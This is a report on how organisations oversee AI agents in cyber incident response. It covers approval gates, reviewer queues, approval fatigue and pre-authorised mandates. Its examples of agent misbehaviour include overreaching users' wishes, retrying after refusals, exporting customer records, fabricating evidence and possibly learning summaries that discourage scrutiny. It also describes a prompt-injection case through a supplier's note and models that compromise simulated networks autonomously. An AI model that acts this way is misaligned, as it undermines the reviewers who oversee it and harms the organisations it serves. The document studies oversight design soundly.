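# Human-in-command and human-in-the-loop oversight of AI in cyber response, and who answers for delegated decisions

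## What AI does in cyber response, and what the oversight terms mean

Cyber incident response means detecting an intrusion into an organisation's computers, stopping it from spreading, removing the intruder and restoring normal service. People have traditionally done most of this, using software to collect evidence and carry out routine steps. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and other software to complete it, can now do much of it. An agent can read an alert, search the logs, work out which machines look compromised and disconnect them, possibly before anyone on duty has opened the alert. An organisation that uses such an agent must decide which actions it may take without a person's approval, and who answers for the damage if an action goes wrong.

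Policy documents use three terms for the human role in AI cyber response: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. These are not stricter and looser degrees of the same kind of oversight, though people often use them that way. The difference is easiest to see in a concrete case.

### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

Suppose that at 2:10 on a Sunday morning an intruder logs in to the network of a mid-sized manufacturer with a password stolen from someone in accounts. The intruder plans to use ransomware, software that encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them, and then demand money for the key. Encrypting one laptop would not bring much of a ransom, so the intruder first explores the network, collecting more passwords and moving from the laptop towards the servers.

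At 2:25 monitoring software on the laptop raises an alert because a program has tried to copy passwords from memory. The alert joins a queue at the security operations centre (SOC), the in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. An analyst has to find out whether the alert is real, and checks if the laptop's owner ever works at this hour and where else the account has logged in tonight. If the answers suggest an attack, the analyst opens the playbook for suspected ransomware, a prepared sequence of response steps that people or software can execute.

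The next step is containment, which means stopping the intrusion from spreading. The analyst cuts the laptop off from everything except the SOC's own tools, suspends the account, ends its open sessions and blocks the outside address the intruder connected from. The team then looks for anything the intruder left behind, such as hidden programs and extra accounts, and closes the intruder's way in. Recovery means rebuilding machines and restoring data from backups, after checking that the intruder did not reach the backups. A review follows some days later. In practice, teams routinely find another infected machine while cleaning up the last one, and go back to containment.

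Software has automated parts of cyber response for years. A scripted playbook can isolate a laptop whenever a particular alert fires, and it will do so every time, whether or not that is the right response. An AI agent chooses its own steps. It can detect that a stolen account also opened a session on a file server, check the server, and assemble a response that nobody scripted. This is useful against an intruder who improvises, but the agent's owner cannot list in advance everything the agent might do, only what its access allows.

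Most steps in the playbook have small consequences. If the AI isolates one laptop by mistake, one person loses a morning's work. Three decisions have much larger consequences, and most of the argument about oversight concerns them.

If the intruder has obtained an administrator's password, the surest containment may be to disconnect every site or cancel every employee's credentials at once, but the defenders would then be stopping production themselves. If the intruder is inside the system through which customers place their orders, shutting it down protects the customers' data but leaves them unable to order. If the stolen files are on a rented server that belongs to another company, perhaps in another country, an agent with the right tools could break in and delete them. The manufacturer would then be acting outside its own network, on a machine whose owner never agreed to it and may well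 be a victim too.

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has published a framework for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that it considers the action's reach (how many machines, accounts, customers or outside parties it affects), impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is low-risk on nearly all of these measures. A company-wide shutdown is risky because of its reach and impact, even though someone can undo it. The effects of entering a stranger's server are hard to predict because the defender knows almost nothing about what else runs there.

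### Three terms and where they came from

The term "loop" comes from engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Its output feeds back into its input, which closes the loop. Engineers could then ask whether a person was part of the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds this use of the term in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems with one.

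The phrase then spread to weapons policy. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both while supervised by an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without human input. Many people in the armed forces now take "the loop" to mean the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the fighter pilot John Boyd described, but DiNapoli points out that the phrase's use for automated systems is older.

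"Human in command" has a separate origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body of employers, trade unionists and civil-society groups that advises the EU's institutions, called for a human-in-command approach in a 2017 opinion on AI's effects on society. The press release on the opinion, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, as saying that she meant more than technical control. She said people should also decide whether, when and how AI enters everyday life, including which tasks they hand over to it. Her examples were jobs, care and medical decisions. The idea was originally about who decides how AI is used, and did not refer to a particular machine or decision cycle.

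*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, brought the terms together. The guidelines set out seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight, and name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to meet it.

Naming the three approaches does not settle what each requires of a SOC. The weapons definitions of "in" and "on" carry over with little change, and Muller's account supplies the core of the third:

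- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Human in command:** a person decides whether, when and within what limits the system is used, and can override or withdraw it.

The arrangements differ in what happens if nobody answers the phone at 2:25 on Sunday. With a human in the loop, the laptop stays connected and the intruder carries on. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop and nobody checks whether it was right to do so. With a human in command, the outcome depends on what instructions that person set for exactly this situation, and a person who set none had little command over it.

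"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe what a person does about an action as it happens, while "in command" describes who has authority over the system. The two can vary independently. The manufacturer's head of security, who is in command, may put other people in the loop by ordering an approval gate, the point at which a proposed action waits for a person's yes or no, for every change to the factory network but none for laptops. The night analyst at a hired SOC may approve forty isolations in a shift without being in command, because the analyst cannot change what the agent may propose, reduce its access or switch it off. A firm can also have approvers but nobody in command if it buys an agent, leaves the vendor's default settings alone and never names anyone with the power to withdraw it.

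An organisation can therefore have both a human in the loop and a human in command, but for each kind of action it has to choose whether a person decides at the time or beforehand, in a mandate. A mandate is a written set of actions that an AI system may take without further approval, with its limits, owner and expiry date.

### Drawing the loop

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop judging AI by loops. The objection most relevant to cyber response, which DiNapoli takes from a 2024 essay by Joseph Chapa, is that a person's place relative to the loop depends entirely on how one draws the loop.

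An example is adaptive cruise control, which slows a car by itself when something appears ahead. If the loop includes steering the car and deciding when to switch the cruise control on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, the same driver, doing the same things in the same car, is on the loop, monitoring the system.

In a SOC, too, the label depends on where the loop is drawn. Suppose an agent isolates machines without asking while an analyst watches. The analyst is on the loop for a single isolation, but in the loop for the whole incident, which the analyst opened and will close. The head of security who signed the contract is in the loop for the agent's deployment, even when off duty. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise "a human in the loop" for this agent. The broadest reading, which excludes no system,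 is a remark DiNapoli quotes from James Baker's *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) that a human is always in the loop in some manner because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it.

DiNapoli also complains that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does. It covers both an operator who understands the situation and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on. The example is C-RAM, an army system that detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some writers count the operator as out of the loop. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles for a human in the loop, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and being a "warm body" whose job the rule protects. An analyst with a long alert queue could end up in any of these roles, and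 how well people review an AI's proposals is an empirical question.

DiNapoli argues that attention to the human in the loop hides the designers, testers and buyers who shaped the decision earlier. The example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In cyber response, designers, testers and buyers choose which logs the agent can read, what the approval screen shows and how long the analyst has before a request lapses.

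DiNapoli concedes that loops may help to describe "solitary, isolated, and defined" decision cycles, so more of the oversight vocabulary remains useful than the article's title suggests.

Incident response is full of those. The rule "The agent cannot cancel an administrator's credentials until the duty manager approves" specifies the action, the approval required and the person who gives it, and an auditor can test it. "Our SOC keeps a human in the loop" leaves out all three. The oversight terms work when applied to a specified action, but not as a description of a whole system.

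DiNapoli proposes "meaningful human control" instead, which considers how much control people keep over the whole human-machine system, from development to use. The proposal resembles human in command, but it concerns military targeting, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber operations, so applying the proposal to a company's SOC needs further argument. Human in command can also be an empty role, since an executive who signs a mandate without reading it has about as little control as a person in the loop who only presses a button.

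### How little time there is

The form of oversight matters partly because there isn't always time to ask someone for approval. Security companies measure "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. If approval to isolate the first machine takes longer than that, the intruder has already reached another one, and isolating the first no longer contains the intrusion.

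The models that could run such an attack have improved quickly in 2026. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It found that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

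Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

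The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found limits. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges against real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the top "Elite" class.

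People may also be able to keep up with an attack that takes fifteen hours. A SOC that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have about 14 hours to stop it. The new factor in the test is the price. At $168 a network, an attacker can afford to try many networks at once, at any hour, and each attempt can generate a series of decisions for someone to approve. The approver also has to decide before the intruder's next move, which may come long before the attack ends.

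Attackers are already using agents outside the laboratory. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It adds that attackers are exploiting only old weaknesses, which they now find faster and more cheaply.

Chismon's September post mostly explains why defenders' agents cannot move as fast as attackers' agents. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's agent often has no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Some board members would see little difference between that outage and one caused by an attacker, Chismon wrote, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone." Chismon concludes that a human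 has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. The NCSC is nonetheless building an agentic defence system, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

Both considerations are sound, and they conflict most when the override window is short. The override window is the time in which a qualified person can still stop or reverse an action before serious harm follows. There is also limited time to act before delay causes harm. If the intruder will reach the servers in fourteen minutes and the duty manager needs twenty to log in, requiring the manager's approval to isolate the laptop amounts to deciding to leave it connected.

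Politicians have mostly taken up the broader idea. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is command in Muller's sense, which concerns who decides what AI is for and whether people can take that decision back. A government could sign up to the compact and still let an AI agent isolate laptops without human approval.

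## Human in the loop: approving each action

An approval gate protects an organisation only if somebody answers in time and can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving agents, includes one that an approval step might have prevented. Somebody sent a financial firm's reconciliation agent a request that looked like routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and it appeared in the log only after the data was gone. A reviewer might still have approved it, because the request looked ordinary.

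### One request at the gate

By 2:40 on Sunday morning, the manufacturer's agent has found that the stolen account also opened a session on a file server that the order department and the warehouse both use. The agent proposes to disconnect the server, but the manufacturer requires a person to approve actions on servers, so the agent has to wait. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, recommends that the software pause the action, show the reviewer the context, record the decision and resume accordingly.

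A reviewer can only approve a specific action, such as "disconnect this server from everything except the SOC's tools until 6:00". "Contain the threat" is too vague because it could mean many different actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend taking the details from a trusted record of the pending action, because the agent's own description may be wrong. If the details change after approval, the software should check again.

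The reviewer also needs to know what led up to the request. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. Similarly, during containment, four requests to disconnect four servers may each look modest, though together they stop the factory from shipping anything.

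Whoever approves an action also needs to understand it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) describes Microsoft's "digital escorts", which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Pentagon rules restricted foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so engineers in China prepared changes and less skilled escorts in the US entered them, often without understanding them. At the manufacturer, the night analyst can judge whether the intrusion is real but may not know what stops working in the warehouse when the server goes offline, and the person who does know is asleep.

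That is one reason to refer a decision to a superior. Others are that the action's scope exceeds the analyst's authority or that evidence is missing. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built has separate verdicts for "violation" and "unknown", so that it never treats missing evidence as a sign of safety. A gate could send every "unknown" to the duty manager. But referral takes time, since the manager initially knows less than the analyst and may have other requests waiting. Alerting the manager when the request first arrives is quicker than waiting until the analyst refers it.

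An approval gate needs a default for when nobody answers. Engineers who design operator controls distinguish management by consent, in which the system waits for approval, from management by exception, in which it acts unless someone objects. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time left. Strictly speaking, a gate that lets an action through after ten minutes without a reply provides human-on-the-loop oversight with a ten-minute delay.

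Waiting for approval makes sense only when a wrong action would do more damage than the intruder's next step. People who work in SOCs disagree about how often that is the case. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated response was too risky altogether. They could both be right about different actions, because unlocking an account takes a minute and restarting a production line may take a day.

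If nobody answers about the file server, the agent could also take a middle course, blocking the server's internet connections but leaving it available inside the company. This would make it harder to steal files without closing the warehouse, and would give the manager time to wake up.

### The arithmetic of delay

How long a request waits depends mostly on how busy the reviewer is. Suppose that requests arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and that one reviewer can handle μ an hour. The simplest queue model gives:

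mean time to decision = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs five minutes for each request can handle 12 an hour. When 6 requests arrive an hour, the mean time to a decision is 10 minutes, with five spent waiting and five under review. When 10 arrive an hour, the mean rises to 30 minutes, even though the reviewer works at the same speed.

The last column of the table compares this with the fourteen minutes that the intruder needed to reach the servers in the earlier example.

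| Requests per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to decision | Decisions taking over 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 39% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 79% |

In the queueing model, even a reviewer who is idle half the time responds too late to a quarter of the requests. At 12 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

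The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes a single reviewer who takes requests in order and does nothing else, and a queue that has had time to settle. Real intrusions break the first assumption badly, because an agent that discovers thirty infected laptops may send thirty requests at once. At five minutes each, the reviewer decides the last one after two and a half hours. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for an Australian government department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way multi-agent systems fail. A SOC can shorten the wait for urgent requests by moving them to the front or calling in a second reviewer.

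Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, which drops the assumption about review times:

mean wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary. In the simple model c² is 1, so the middle term drops out. Suppose instead that nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32. The average is still five minutes, but c² is now about 3.2. At 10 requests an hour, the mean time to decision rises from 30 minutes to 58 because each long review delays the requests queued behind it.

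A reviewer can always shorten the queue by looking less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. It cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less often valid. Similarly, in Bartolucci and Vivo's theoretical model, a rational reviewer with a long queue checks only the riskier items and spends less time on those. A SOC that measures only how fast its analysts clear requests could therefore mistake careless review for good performance.

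### What reviewers catch

Concern about inattentive supervisors long predates AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when it fails. Later researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in settings such as aviation found that people overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice.

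A Microsoft trial tested security analysts for both errors. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to each pick out the malicious emails in a set of 25. A control group of 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's agent, and 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. Bono planted one false "malicious" verdict and one false "not malicious" verdict in each set.

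When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email "not malicious", 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the danger, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict also judged the email malicious, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that was not significant. Some of this trust was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

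An approval gate cannot catch the first error, because an agent that mistakenly classifies a machine as clean sends the reviewer no request. The gate can only catch wrong proposals to act, and in this trial the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught slightly under half of the false alarms.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) found more independent judgement among analysts in a working SOC. Two of the researchers worked in a university's SOC for fourteen months and built an agent that investigates alerts and drafts reports but cannot change anything. In the last months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. They kept at least part of its text on 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%, and on 34 tickets they deleted the action it recommended. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the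 agent had made it up.

So these analysts were reviewing the agent's recommendations, not just approving them. But three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets, the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and nobody independently checked whether they were right to delete the 34 recommendations. The median ticket took 11.5 minutes to close, including interruptions and the agent's investigation. At that rate, an analyst could handle about five an hour, well under the 12 in the queue example.

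Other work on SOCs contains less about approval. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, summarises a study of 45 analysts in one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned the meaning of commands. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, and a few admitted that they did not always verify the AI's output. One manager explained that people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

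The largest samples come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

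This decline is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The testers had no systems of their own at stake, so a SOC analyst would probably do better than 13.6%, but there is less reason to expect an analyst to avoid the decline over a long shift.

Many users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. One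 interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. A SOC's approval gate should therefore let a reviewer forbid the agent's goal as well as the particular step.

Reviewers may not notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes caused a visible failure and sometimes introduced a defect that passed the available checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, even though many of them ran checks. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to test whether analysts are paying attention.

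*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) takes the pessimistic view furthest. It is a position paper, with no experiment or sample of its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents produce more material than people can review, that users approve requests out of fatigue, and that people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer." They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

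Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Tests of programmers give good support to the argument about fatigue. The claim that skills decline over years is more speculative for SOCs, because much of the evidence comes from outside them, including an essay-writing experiment, and the feedback loop is so far a hypothesis.

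### Is the gate the bottleneck?

In AFCEA's *The Intent Architect*, which won second place in a 2026 essay contest, technology journalist David Geer argues against requiring approval for each action. Geer writes that most SOCs still require a person's approval to isolate a server, and that against an autonomous attacker a "20-minute approval window is an eternity." Geer gives no source for the twenty minutes, but the queue model produces that figure for a reviewer who receives nine requests an hour. Geer would instead have a commander state an intent beforehand, such as keeping core services running 99.9% of the time while instantly isolating any machine that shows unauthorised movement. These two instructions conflict when the suspicious machine runs a core service, which is when people most want to require approval.

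The Cipher Brief piece has a better argument, because it does not depend on how fast attackers are. If reviewers approve whatever they see, their review delays the response without reducing the risk. The piece recommends either making the review real, by slowing the system or narrowing its scope, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing controls for that. Some security chiefs agree that there is too much to review by hand. One whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of incident response.

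Companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to take this side. Anthropic published its figures while announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests in Claude Code, a change it says makes its models more practical for long tasks. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test of 1,053 people. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker than the test because people choose which mode to use for which work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which surely include disconnecting a company's file server.

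Steve Durbin defends human approval in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*. Durbin runs the Information Security Forum, an association that develops security guidance for large companies. He argues that an autonomous system feeds its own outputs into its next decision, and that few organisations can guarantee the data it started from were sound. He therefore wants human in the loop to be the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems. He accepts automated containment in the first seconds of an attack, with a hand-off to people when confidence drops or the stakes get too high. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, discussed in the previous section, also wants a human to weigh defensive actions.

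A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night do look like data theft, and the model lacked the information that these were routine. Anyone who worked there would have spotted the mistake at once, but an agent with the authority to act on the alerts could have cut off the backups, which the company would need after a ransomware attack.

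The two sides disagree mainly about how many such errors reviewers catch, and how much delay is acceptable for each one caught. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about three of the 20, and reviewers who did as well as Microsoft's analysts did on false alarms would stop about nine. Either way, the 980 correct actions are delayed, which comes to about 360 for each error caught at the lower rate and a little over 100 at the higher one. That much delay looks excessive for laptops, but it may be worthwhile for a server that the warehouse depends on, especially if the organisation can raise the catch rate.

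### Testing the remedies

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's data give this some support, since its users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may consider a few large decisions more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A SOC could ask the reviewer to approve one containment plan instead of five separate actions. In the queue model, this cuts requests from 10 an hour to two. But if each plan takes 15 minutes to review, the mean time to decision is still 30 minutes, so grouping shortens it only if reviewing a plan takes less than 15 minutes.

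Rules that people write in advance can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that exceed what the user wanted. In a first sample of 94 participants, rules that users wrote themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action. Only 16 people were in the rule-writing group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Approval was also unreliable, since people asked to approve each action accepted 40% of the overreaching requests they saw across the study. Dropping approval of each action can be sensible, but it requires better rules than a tired user would write. The next section covers such rules.

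Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first display was a conventional prompt, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log. The fourth showed the same facts as the third, but stated the combined consequence in a sentence and linked it to the evidence.

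| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence added a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this could be chance, because the interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The summary's accuracy also depends on the software behind it, which detected 89% of the violations in a separate test.

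The best display took 17 seconds longer than the conventional prompt and cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Real incidents are harder to judge than these scenarios, but 17 seconds is small next to a ten-minute queue, so the time saved by leaving out evidence doesn't justify the extra unsafe approvals.

The evidence must also be easy to check. The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study hardly used the agent when it reported its lookups as text, which it could have made up. They used it more after the researchers changed the software to attach screenshots of the original sources. Only three tickets came before the change, so the increase is more an observation than a test result.

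**Two-person approval.** Some SOCs already apply the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to approve a new playbook before anyone uses it. People described this practice to Thurner and colleagues but did not measure its effect on live requests. By a rough calculation, two reviewers who used the best display and erred independently would both approve about 6% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for one reviewer. They would also both approve only 74% of legitimate requests, compared with 86% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer starts after the first has finished and has an equally long queue, the mean time to decision doubles.

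If two approvers read the same misleading summary, their mistakes will not be independent. A second approver adds more if they know something the first does not, as the warehouse manager does about the file server. A second approval seems worth the delay for a few actions with wide effects, but wasteful for actions on laptops.

A low refusal rate can mean that the agent is good or that reviewers are not checking the requests. Planting known errors among the requests shows which. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that reviewers who miss an error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Durbin wants exercises in which the tools are wrong, slow or compromised.

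A drill needs enough planted errors to measure the catch rate reliably. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so pooling a whole team's results is better than ranking individuals. The errors should come both early and late in shifts, given how sharply Anthropic's testers declined. The SOC should also record how long each decision took and how many correct requests the reviewers refused, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every planted error.

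Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and people who know what is being measured will adjust their work to score well. A manager who uses the results to punish analysts will probably get more refusals, whether or not they are warranted. The gate must discard the planted errors even when the reviewer approves them, or the drill itself will cause an outage.

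## Human in command: authorising actions in advance

The manufacturer's agent could have isolated the laptop as soon as the alert came in at 2:25 if the head of security had authorised it in advance to isolate laptops without asking. A written authorisation of this kind is a mandate.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calls this a pre-authorised "action envelope". An accountable person sets its bounds. The agent acts at full speed within them, and people audit its actions afterwards. For any other action, it must wait for approval, and if there is no time to wait, it cannot act. An urgent action qualifies for the envelope only if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate.

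### Writing a mandate

Many organisations use AI for security tasks without a written policy. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 39% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy, and 41% used it under a strict policy. Without a written record of what its agent may do, a team has to work this out from tool settings and the memory of whoever chose them.

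Zeltser's matrix has one row for each kind of security work where an agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records five decisions: how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person approves or reverses its actions, what harm remains possible, and what reopens the decision, including an expiry date.

The matrix has five levels of independence. At level 0 the AI plays no part, and at level 1 it only advises. At level 2 a person approves each action. At level 3 the agent acts alone within recorded limits and people handle the exceptions. At level 4 people only review its work afterwards. Zeltser sets the level separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, so the same agent might read logs at level 4 and delete files at level 2.

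An action counts as a write if the agent can undo every change itself, in the same system and with the authority it already has, and as a delete if it can't. Isolating a laptop is a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a delete, because restarting it does not restore the contents of its memory, which may have been the only evidence of what the intruder did. Quarantining a file is also a delete, because recovery depends on a saved copy that the security product eventually erases.

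In Zeltser's sample row for isolating machines, an analyst approves every isolation at first. Once isolations have been accurate for a quarter, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when a detection is highly reliable. Isolating any server or a sixth workstation still requires approval from the person leading the incident response. After two false isolations in a quarter, the agent needs approval for every isolation again.

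A quarter without errors can be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the agent made 30 isolations and all were right, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. A fixed limit on the number of errors also favours agents that act rarely. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time and isolates 200 machines a quarter will make about four mistakes and lose its authority, while one that is wrong 10% of the time but isolates only ten machines will make about one mistake and keep it. A mandate should therefore set a maximum error rate and a minimum number of cases.

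For the manufacturer, a mandate to isolate laptops might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Disconnect an office laptop from everything except the SOC's tools |
| Condition | A highly reliable detection of password theft or ransomware |
| Limit | Five laptops per incident and ten per day; no servers or factory machines |
| Times | Any hour, except during a planned migration |
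| Beyond the limit | Ask the duty manager |
| Way back | The help desk can reconnect a laptop, and tests this every month |
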